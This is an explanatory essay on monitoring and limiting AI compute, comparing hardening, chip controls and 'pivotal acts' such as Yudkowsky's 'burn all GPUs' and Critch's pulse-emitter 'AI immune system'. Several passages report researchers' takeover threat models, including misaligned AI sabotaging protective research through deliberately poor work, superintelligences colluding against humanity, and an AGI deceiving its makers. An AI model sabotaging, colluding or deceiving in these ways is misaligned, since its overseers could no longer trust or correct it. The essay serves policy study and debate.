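# Monitoring and Enforcing Limits on AI Compute: Where Defence Ends and a Pivotal Act Begins

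## What are hardening, a pivotal act and compute monitoring?

Researchers who expect AI to become dangerous have proposed hardening, compute monitoring and pivotal acts as ways to protect people from it. Hardening makes targets more difficult to attack without acting against the attacker. For example, software companies fix flaws in their programs, and health agencies watch for new diseases. In compute monitoring, an authority tracks the specialised chips that AI developers need, so that it knows who could be building a dangerous system. It may also have the power to stop them. A pivotal act, a term from a small community of AI safety writers, is a single action that drastically raises the chance that humanity comes through the arrival of advanced AI safely. The best-known example is destroying the world's AI chips, so a plan to monitor chips can raise the question of whether it would lead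 to destroying them.

### Training runs, chips and FLOP

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run is the process that sets the weights. The developer's computers feed the model a batch of text or other data, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch. Developers then train the model further to make it follow instructions or solve harder problems. Definitions of a training run differ on whether they include this later training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, includes it.

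All of this computation consists of multiplying and adding. One multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Miles and miles per hour differ in the same way.

An AI chip performs many of these operations at the same time, while an ordinary processor performs only a few. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed to draw images on screens and researchers adopted for AI around 2010. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, reaches 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would need more than a century to do that much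 arithmetic, so developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster. The chips divide the work and exchange partial results, so they need very fast connections and are usually at one site.

Because there are many kinds of AI chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough. Scher and colleagues compare chips by their speed on 16-bit numbers, while *AI Chip Owners*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses 8-bit numbers where a chip supports them. On Epoch AI's scale, one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

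A FLOP total measures how much computation was used, which only loosely predicts a model's ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. A limit that rules out dangerous models today may therefore fail to do so in a few years.

### Why compute became the point of control

Tim Hwang drew attention to the political importance of computing power in 2018. The fullest early statement of the case was *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It started from the inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms, compute and the people who combine them. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can easily copy them once they are published, and the same is true of a finished model if its weights leak. In the 1970s the US government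 tried and failed to restrict a single encryption algorithm, RSA. Compute, by contrast, is physical, and only one user can occupy a given piece of it at a time.

Sastry and colleagues identified four properties that make compute governable. Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings and draw megawatts of power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can stop others from using them. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, whereas no one can measure a research team's talent this way. Their supply is also concentrated, with only a handful of firms making them.

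Monitoring and limiting compute would not matter if developers could build leading models without much of it, but so far they have not. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010, growing about 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and most of the increase came from spending on larger clusters.

Sastry and colleagues separated three uses an authority could make of its control over compute. It could gain visibility, for instance by requiring companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. It could allocate compute, steering it towards research that benefits the public. Or it could enforce rules by capping the connections between chips, disabling chips remotely or requiring several parties to approve a risky run. Only the first is monitoring in the strict sense, and monitoring does not by itself stop anyone.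 The co-authors disagreed over which of the measures, if any, were desirable. They warned of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and power concentrating in whoever runs the system, and they advised regulators to leave small-scale computing alone.

Satellite images may reveal a data centre, but they don't show whether the computers inside are training an AI model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI.

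### Who makes and owns the chips in 2026

An advanced AI chip combines a logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply its data. A process called advanced packaging joins them. Very few companies can make these parts or join them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic dies. TSMC also essentially controls advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and the memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

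TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, which includes simpler chips for cars and appliances, is lower but growing. It reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9%, and SMIC, the leading Chinese firm, had 5.4%.

AI chips may be easier to count through packaging and memory than through logic. Epoch AI estimates that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic went into other products, so an inspector at a logic factory would have to pick out AI chips from a much larger output.

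Chip design has more competitors than it appeared to in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%. Voronoi's *Ranked*, an infographic and therefore a weak source, puts Nvidia at 65.5% of the AI computing power that the main makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google a distant second. The newer figure is lower partly because it includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. China is also building its own supply. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

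Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) then held 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or any capacity they rent abroad. An agreement that bound the American and Chinese owners would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute, but some of the owners grouped as "other" in these estimates are unidentified.

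### Hardening and defensive acceleration

Hardening is older than AI and takes many forms. In October 2024 an AI agent that Google built to search for software flaws found one in SQLite, a database program that runs inside most smartphones. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began sequencing samples from international air passengers, which gives doctors earlier warning of a new virus, whether it came from nature or a laboratory. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. They restored power within hours because the grid could still work without its computers.

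In each case the defenders could act without knowing who the attacker was or where he lived. They needed authority only over their own software, airports or switches, and no one else had to give anything up. Some protective measures fit this description less well. Many companies that make DNA to order check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers. This protects the public, as an airport programme does, but by withholding a material from a would-be attacker. A rule on chip sales works the same way.

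Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, turned hardening into a general strategy in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He was replying both to people who wanted all technology to advance as fast as possible and to people who wanted to slow AI down by concentrating control over it. He proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and called this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the d could also stand for decentralised or democratic. The essay covers physical defence, from sturdier infrastructure to protection against disease, and digital defence, from secure software to tools that help people judge what they read. The strategy appealed to Buterin largely for political reasons, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector.

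Even he does not treat hardening and control over chips as strict alternatives. In a follow-up essay of January 2025, he considered the ability to cut the compute available worldwide by 90 to 99% for a year or two, as a fallback if milder measures proved too weak.

### Pivotal acts

The standard example of a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes an AI system that its makers would use to "burn all GPUs" so that nobody else could train a more dangerous one. Yudkowsky did not recommend this. He used it as a stand-in of roughly the right size because he thought the measures people might really take were harder to discuss in public. A pivotal act differs from other useful measures in the size of its effect. A better virus filter or a sensible law might raise the odds of a good outcome from 50% to 51%,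 which is worthwhile but leaves the situation much as it was. Burning all GPUs would change the situation of every AI developer in the world. Writers dispute how broadly the term applies, in particular whether it covers slow changes by many institutions as well as a single act by one actor.

### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose that a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents exists and no authority knows about it. It would be small by industry standards, at one two-thousandth of the chips sold by the end of 2025 and well under 1% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had access to that year. The chips would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices and draw about 10 megawatts, nearly as much as 8,000 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the building could measure as little as 2,000 square metres, with an unusually large array of cooling towers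 beside it. They cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. They also think 10,000 chips is about the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably identify, and only if the owner doesn't try to conceal it.

What the cluster could do depends on where the limit lies. Scher and colleagues propose that an international body monitor every training run above 10²² FLOP and that states ban every run above 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten list two more permissive proposals that set the ban at 10²⁷. The table gives the time a cluster needs to reach each figure if its chips run at half their rated speed, a common allowance for network and other delays.

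| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 8 months |

Under the strictest proposal, the hidden cluster could break the ban in a few days. Under the looser ones, it would have to run undiscovered for more than six years to do so, and it would matter much less.

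If the cluster is in a state that signed the limit, its government has promised that no such cluster exists on its territory outside the monitoring system. The other signatories have a recognised claim to ask questions and perhaps to send inspectors. The government may have built the cluster itself, or it may not have known about it. It may also insist that the machines are used for weather forecasting. Somebody then has to decide whether a breach has occurred and what happens if the state refuses an inspection.

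If the same cluster is in a state that never signed the agreement, no one has broken a promise. Export controls might have kept the chips out, but the chips are already there. Scher and colleagues propose that signatories help, or at least not obstruct, one another in taking reasonable measures to prevent dangerous AI development in states outside the agreement. This would subject those states to a rule they never accepted. The available measures range from diplomacy and sanctions to sabotage and military force, and the cluster's owner is unlikely to see military force as defence. Disabling this one cluster would barely change the world's supply of compute. A lasting ability to disable any such cluster, anywhere, would give whoever held it far more power.

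Finally, suppose that a company owns the cluster and has hidden it from its own government. That government has courts and police, and it can cut off the electricity. But the owner may not be the user. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent most of their compute from other firms, so the owner, the user and the government may each know only part of what the cluster is doing. The government also can't tell the purpose of a training run from the number of FLOP it uses. The company might be training a model to find flaws in software so that it can repair them, which is hardening, and a limit on training would stop that run as well as one meant for attack. Or the company might plan to use the finished model to disable every other large cluster in the world, in which case the 10,000 chips would be the means of a pivotal act.

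## Why stop a dangerous training run instead of withstanding what it produces?

An authority that found the hidden cluster could leave it running and prepare for whatever the finished model might do. Governments handle most dangerous technology this way. They let people drive cars and buy chemicals, and they pay for crash barriers, warning labels and hospitals. The case for acting during training is that preparation might fail against a very capable AI and that nobody would get a second chance.

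Scher and colleagues make this case briefly in their draft treaty. They think defensive technology is worth building but expect it to fall short. AI will probably help someone create at least one weapon that is cheap to use and too hard to defend against, possibly a biological one. Engineers could eventually use AI to secure every important computer system, but attackers might have capable AI before that work was finished. Superintelligence might also invent new kinds of technology, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation, and defenders cannot prepare for weapons that nobody has imagined. Scher and colleagues consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They offer no measurements to support this judgement, which concerns inventions that do not exist yet.

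### Attacks that cost less than defence

The forum post *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* makes this argument more precisely. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at human level in all kinds of mental work.) Some weapons favour the attacker, because a strike costs less than protection against it. Some contests favour the more intelligent side, so a slightly cleverer AI could beat a rival that has many more drones. These properties make prevention necessary only if the weapon is also cheap to develop or easy to develop in secret. Nuclear weapons heavily favour the attacker, but making them requires scarce uranium and a complicated industrial process, which has helped other countries keep the number of nuclear powers to about nine. If a small group could make an equally destructive weapon in a garage, nobody could enforce a ban on it.

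An attacker can search for one weapon that meets these conditions, so a defender has to be ready for all of them. This is the strongest part of the argument, though history gives some reason to doubt it. Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost the war. The post tentatively answers that most aggressors avoid destroying what they want to seize, whereas an AI might want to remove any future competitor.

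AI still resembles nuclear weapons at the training stage, because training requires thousands of expensive chips that an authority could control. Once trained, an AI might devise a hundred different weapons, some of them cheap. An authority that controls the chips can stop the training run without having to predict which weapons the AI would devise.

### What a defensive AI may do

The obvious alternative is to use good AI against bad AI. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes concluded that this would fail in many scenarios, because attack might be easier than defence, the defenders might lack resources, and people might not trust a good AGI with the powers it needed. For example, an AI system might be able to protect a country's power grid only with full control of every machine on the network. The grid's operator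 might be reluctant to grant that access because it would also be useful to a hostile system.

Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or general resilience would solve these problems. That left him with extreme measures: forcibly preventing everybody from building AGI, letting a friendly AGI handle defence without humans being able to correct it, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He thought people were unlikely to take any of them, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI aggressively and partly because small mistakes could be disastrous. His argument is therefore nearly as discouraging for those who want to stop training as for those who want to harden targets.

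The law also constrains defenders. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that a hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers and hire people with stolen money. A court can hold a defensive AI's owner responsible. A security company's AI can protect a client's computers but has few legal options outside them. A police AI could act only in its own state, and only after someone had broken a law. If an AI could gain power without breaking any law, the police would have no grounds to stop it. A limit on training would give them grounds much earlier, because a training run that exceeded the limit would itself be illegal.

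Barten and Martin think defenders have some advantages, since they can expect money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. But they warn that layers of protection are useless if an attacker can win everything through one weak area. They rate biology as strongly favouring attack, cyber conflict as moderately favouring it, and the balance in other areas as unclear or dependent on circumstances. They call these ratings speculative, and AI helped to write parts of the post, so the ratings are weak evidence. They conclude that the overall balance remains uncertain.

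### The case for relying on defence

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), shares much of the alarm in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm. He also agrees that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer.

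Christiano disagrees about what follows. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that by the time one system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker systems would already have transformed research. Aligned systems among them could shorten the dangerous period in several ways, so no single act would have to be decisive. They could speed up alignment research and show people convincingly that unaligned AI is a danger. They could also use up what he calls the "free energy" that a rogue AI would need to grow explosively, meaning unused opportunities such as unpatched computers or profitable work that nobody is doing yet.

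Christiano also objects to the power that a pivotal act would require. A laboratory strong enough to shut down everyone else's computers could dictate any other policy, and governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political persuasion is more likely to restrict powerful computers, even though success would be historically unusual. His objection therefore applies to a laboratory that imposes a limit by force and much less to a law or treaty that sets the same limit. He notes that he states most of his disagreements without argument, and the hopeful part of his view depends on aligned systems existing in time and remaining nearly as capable as the most capable ones.

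In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin also warns that superintelligent AI could irreversibly disempower humanity. But in *My response to AI 2027*, published that July, he favours putting more effort into protecting against threats than into pursuing their sources. The essay responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and may kill everyone by 2030. Kokotajlo reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it passage by passage in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025).

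Buterin wants defence to rely more on protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less on stopping every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"). He argues that stopping every attacker takes a dominant power that watches everyone, and the world has no such power. Rival states would see an attempt to create one as a threat. A powerful AI might also take over a central system of control and turn it against the people it was meant to protect, which is a serious objection to any worldwide off switch for chips.

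Buterin also doubts that an attack would be as clean as the one in *AI 2027*, where a bioweapon kills almost everybody at once. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest could surely fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario, and that defenders would have more room if AI developed more slowly. He agrees that defence is preferable where it works, but says societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible for everyone to wear body armour all the time.

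Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before those delusions appeared. The example shows that firms don't always build a defence in advance, even when the technology is within reach, but it is weak evidence about whether they would do so against a danger that governments took seriously.

### An invented example with twenty developers

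A simple model makes the disagreement easier to examine. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate any real risk. Suppose that N developers each have a chance p, every year, of building a system that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Monitoring, together with enforcement, stops such a system before it is finished with chance d. Hardening withstands a finished system with chance h. For one developer to cause a catastrophe, all of these must go wrong, which happens with probability p(1 − d)(1 − h). The chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe in a given year is

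1 − (1 − p(1 − d)(1 − h))^N

With 20 developers and a yearly chance of 2% each, the results are as follows.

| Defence | Risk in 1 year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Monitoring or hardening at 90% | 3.9% | 33% | 70% |
| Both at 90% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 11% |

Ten years with one good defence are as dangerous as one year with none. Even two good defences leave a considerable risk over thirty years, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades. So it matters a great deal whether the dangerous period can be shortened, as Christiano hopes. If aligned AI could end it after three years, the risk with both defences would be about 1.2%.

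Monitoring and hardening enter the formula in the same way, so any reason to prefer one has to come from how well each can work and how much harm it does.

### When failures come together

The formula also unrealistically treats failures as independent. Abram Demski, in the discussion that Kokotajlo opened, observed that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. If all 20 developers shared one flaw that made every system dangerous in 2% of years and none dangerous in the others, the yearly risk without any defence would drop from 33% to 2%. But in a dangerous year, hardening with a 90% chance of withstanding each system would withstand all 20 only 12% of the time, so it would lower the risk from 2% to 1.8%. Monitoring that catches each run 90% of the time would do no better, since it would have to catch all 20.

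Shared flaws also weaken hardening, because the defenders would probably be using AI from the same developers. Kokotajlo expects misaligned systems to sabotage the projects that could stop them. The systems might do poor work on the few protective inventions that mattered while working hard on many others. Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested that a company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, the company would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubted that enough of the staff would agree on what the omission meant. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains, in which case competition between AI companies would offer little protection.

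Monitoring and hardening can also fail against the same opponent. A government skilled enough to hide a cluster from inspectors could probably also get an attack past hardened targets. Suppose both defences always work against the same 18 of the 20 developers and never work against the other two. Each still works 90% of the time on average, but the yearly risk is 4%, ten times the figure in the table for two independent defences. The second defence lowers the risk only if it works against developers who can defeat the first.

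### Can either defence reach 90%?

A 90% target for hardening is demanding because h is the chance of surviving everything a dangerous system ever tries. If the system has five separate ways to cause a catastrophe and tries them all, hardening must succeed about 98% of the time against each to reach 90% overall. An AI that can run for years and learn from failed attempts would raise the requirement further. Nobody has tested hardening against such a system, so nobody knows how close present defences come to 90%. Biology is the doubtful area, because Scher and colleagues and Barten and Martin all suspect that attack has the advantage there.

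Monitoring works only if someone finds the run, decides that it breaks the rule and stops it in time. If each of these three steps succeeds 96.5% of the time, all three succeed only about 90% of the time. Better detection doesn't help if a government refuses to act or a state trains a dangerous system openly. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their own measures would work.

Monitoring also gets harder as training methods improve. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed threefold each year, a run that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 120 in four years. In about six years it would need 16, the number that Scher and colleagues would let people keep outside monitored buildings. A single idea can also cut the requirement suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced it by a factor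 of 7.2. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Without that restriction, they warn, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible.

Monitoring will probably become less effective as AI improves unless governments also restrict research, while hardening could become more effective as defenders patch software and equip buildings. Monitoring is therefore more useful for giving defenders time than for permanently replacing their work.

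### When the argument for stopping training succeeds

The argument for stopping the run holds only if hardened defences cannot withstand at least one kind of attack and the damage would be permanent. Engineers have made flying safe by studying crashes, and a society that could recover from a first AI disaster could improve its defences in the same way. It could not do so if the disaster left nobody able to respond.

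The case for stopping dangerous runs also depends on aligned AI being missing or too far behind. Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagree about how far is too far. Kokotajlo fears that aligned systems six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be tolerable, because a hostile AI would need years to build the physical means for a takeover. If he is right, one careful developer could protect everyone else, and the case for stopping every dangerous run becomes much weaker. The case becomes stronger if careful development takes so long that aligned systems never catch up.

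Finally, enforcement must not cause more danger than it removes. A campaign against foreign clusters could start a war, and people who would abuse a worldwide system of control could take it over. Better defences leave less risk for enforcement to remove, so they justify less force against other people's computers. In the invented example with hardening at 90%, adding monitoring at 90% cuts the yearly risk from 3.9% to 0.4%, so it is worth doing if it adds less than 3.5 percentage points of yearly risk. If hardening reached 99%, monitoring would cut the risk only from 0.4% to 0.04%, and enforcement that carried even a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic war would add more risk than it removed.

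## At what point does defence become a pivotal act?

Even where the comparison of risks favours enforcement, it can take different forms. A parliament could require a licence for large training runs, or a laboratory could break into its rivals' computers and destroy them. Both would stop some dangerous runs, but few people would put them in the same category. Yudkowsky and his colleagues classify such measures by how much they change humanity's prospects. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who shares much of their alarm, pays more attention to who acts and whether anyone else agreed.

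### A definition by effect

The standard definition comes from *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published background material on AI alignment. It defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, which excludes almost everything that only helps for a while. In practice, researchers use the term for actions that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically raise the chance of a good one. Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, such as somebody building an AI that takes over the universe. Researchers narrowed the term because they needed a word for only the beneficial actions.

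The page argues against stretching the term and explains why some readers will want to. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant would rather study how self-driving trucks cause unemployment, because he knows he can finish that paper. He can argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile to one another, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Every step may be true, but his paper is still one tiny influence among thousands, whereas a pivotal act has to make a large difference by itself.

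Arbital illustrates this with a deck of cards containing a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a catastrophe, and the dealing continues until one of them appears. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important. A card that raises the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A joker that prevents anyone from ever drawing an ace would also matter enormously, but it would not necessarily be good, since humanity would lose whatever a red ace might have brought. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would be such a joker.

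One of the page's examples involves no force. An AI with narrow abilities scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each day would give them about 27 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would no longer be racing against everybody else, so the act counts as pivotal.

The page mentions compute monitoring only in its most extreme form, listing a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case. It doesn't explain why the case is borderline. In terms of the card game, the reason may be that such a government would stop the dealing for as long as it lasted but leave the alignment problem unsolved. If even a world government is borderline, a national register of chips falls far short of a pivotal act.

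A definition by effect is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can yet observe the effect. One LessWrong reader asked whether a forum comment would be a pivotal act if it changed the discussion in a way that eventually led somebody to solve alignment. It would be, judged by its results, but Arbital's warning about small influences suggests that it would not. The definition works well enough for its original purpose of helping researchers choose problems that matter. It is less useful to a company that has lost its data centre, because it ignores who acted and by what right, so a unanimous vote and a surprise attack count equally if they improve humanity's chances by the same amount.

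### Why Yudkowsky thinks a weak AI cannot do it

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that building one safe AI would not save anybody, because somebody else would soon build an unsafe one. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. GPUs are widely available, and researchers keep publishing better methods. Even if the most powerful developers all held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He concludes that a safe AI has to do something that stops others from building an unsafe one.

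Many people have hoped for what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal weak act, which an AI would perform while still too weak to be dangerous and which would keep every other AI from destroying the world a year later. It would have to be something that people cannot already do, or there would be no need to wait for the AI. Yudkowsky says that nobody has found such an act and that there is no reason why one should exist.

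He argues that the developers who want to carry on are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, and that if ordinary methods were enough to stop them, somebody could use those methods now. The AI must therefore do something its makers could not work out for themselves, such as burning all GPUs, and an AI that can do that is too capable to be safe through weakness. Good design might still make it safe, but only in the way that a nuclear reactor is safe, where the design has to keep the reaction under control at every moment. The makers also could not limit its skill to the one task, any more than an engineer could build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. They could not let it practise either, because people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all the GPUs.

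The effects would also have to last, since factories could replace the chips. In a forum discussion, Yudkowsky said he meant destroying all clusters of more than four GPUs, preventing anyone from building new ones and withstanding the reaction of governments. Another participant imagined Iceland doing it. Iceland would have to stop other countries from bombing its AI project and keep destroying new GPUs until humanity decided what to do next. Yudkowsky has admitted that he doesn't see how anyone would realistically get into that position, even if the alignment problem were solved.

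This argument is persuasive against a laboratory that hopes to protect the whole world with a modest AI and no political support, but it is weaker as a claim about every possible plan. It rests on a search that has failed so far and a general view of how much power is needed, so it cannot rule out a method nobody has thought of. It also assumes that opponents will stay opponents. One reader of Critch's work pointed out that technical and political ability can substitute for each other. An all-powerful AI would make allies unnecessary, and at the other extreme, a government that had persuaded every other government could manage without AI. Yudkowsky's argument applies to people with few allies, so it doesn't rule out the treaty that Scher and colleagues later drafted at the institute he co-founded, which governments could sign and enforce without an AGI. Christiano also rejects the assumption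 that a single act must remove the danger, since he expects many aligned systems to reduce it together.

### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Critch accepts that no weak pivotal act exists, but he concludes that no single group should be planning a pivotal act, because any such act requires dangerous power.

Critch made his case in two posts in 2022. The earlier one responded to people he had met, at least a dozen of them serious, who wanted the first laboratory with a safe AGI to shut down all its competitors by force. He used "force" to include any method that violates other people's property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. For example, a laboratory might delete its competitors' data, send tiny robots to break their chips, generate a mass media campaign to have them closed by legal means, or demonstrate a frightening weapon and then start bargaining.

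Critch agreed with two of the premises behind this plan: badly aligned AGI could cause human extinction, and if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build it. He denied that the first successful laboratory must therefore stop the others. Before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems, which it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted such things were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. The laboratory would have to act alone only if it could convince nobody outside, and Critch saw no reason to assume that.

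His more original objection was that the intention alone does harm, long before anyone acts on it. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. They will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and as the team grows they will start to suspect one another. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Employees also move between companies, so competitors will probably hear about the plan. They may fear for their property or even their physical safety, and they will race harder to avoid being at the laboratory's mercy. The laboratory's chief executive also has reason to worry, because an employee who is prepared to attack other companies might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the laboratory.

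Critch offered no data for these predictions about how organisations behave, but they are plausible, especially the prediction that a threatened competitor would hurry. A reader of his second post objected that the laboratory's attitude hardly matters, because an aligned AGI would talk its owners out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. This leaves out the harm done before the AGI exists. Competitors would also have to believe that the AGI was aligned and that its owners would take its advice, and they would have little reason to believe either.

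Critch argued that humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware quickly in an emergency, for instance if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is developing one unsafely. But he opposed the idea that the companies building AGI should be the ones planning to build those tools. An electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that burns out electronics, would do less damage to everything else than explosives or a campaign of mass manipulation. But invading other people's property is already frightening, and it would be more so if an AGI did it, because the AGI might be deceiving its makers.

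This separation is useful because it treats who holds the tool as part of the question. But Idea A leaves a gap, since humanity as a whole has no armed forces or emergency services. Some particular government, alliance or agency would have to own the pulse weapons and decide when to fire them.

### A pivotal process and its immune system

In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch tried to describe how humanity could change course without anyone seizing control. He distinguished a pivotal outcome, a large change that makes the world safer, from the way people bring it about. One institution can impose the change through a pivotal act, or many states and companies can each make part of it through a pivotal process.

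Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and emitters around the world can fire non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses at any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One institution that built all of this by itself would be performing a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some organisations would design the emitters, others would manufacture them, and states would install them on their own territory. Critch argued that a pivotal process is safer because it does not change the whole world at once. He also thought it easier, since no laboratory would alarm everyone by trying to remake the world alone, or need to hire people with the outlook of villains. He did not claim that it would succeed, and he left aside whether this immune system would be enough to make the world safe.

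The example combines two kinds of defence that are easy to separate, hardening the internet and using emitters, which are weapons. A data centre's owner might welcome the more secure software but not want a device nearby that could destroy all his machines.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the "world global dictatorship" in charge of the emitters and how it would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence it would use on countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure it would stay friendly to its own citizens. He said he had chosen to talk about burning all GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Nobody can judge whether a vague proposal is as gentle as it sounds until its author describes it in detail.

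An engineer who writes as anonymousaisafety raised a more practical problem in the same comments. He suspected that the pulse emitters would be missiles with a small explosive charge, so the network would launch a missile whenever its software classified something as a rogue AI. The software would have to tell a rogue AI apart from criminal hackers, government spies and security researchers testing a system for weaknesses, and he doubted that the phrase "evidence of a rogue AI" meant anything. He also asked what a network based in the United States would do if the suspicious computer were in China or Russia.

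Even a very accurate detector could do a lot of damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network checks 10,000 data centres every hour and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It would make about 88 million checks a year and destroy about 88 innocent data centres. If people reviewed every alarm and caught 95% of the mistakes, it would still destroy about four. Another commenter added that engineers would have to keep updating the detector to recognise new kinds of AI, and a rogue AI could hack the engineers or corrupt an update. A detector that nobody updated would avoid this danger but would probably miss newer systems.

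Yudkowsky's questions reveal a flaw in Critch's distinction. Fifty states could build the network together and then give one operator the power to fire it. They would have built it through a pivotal process, but that operator could carry out a pivotal act at any time. So it matters how many people must agree before anyone uses the system, as well as how many built it.

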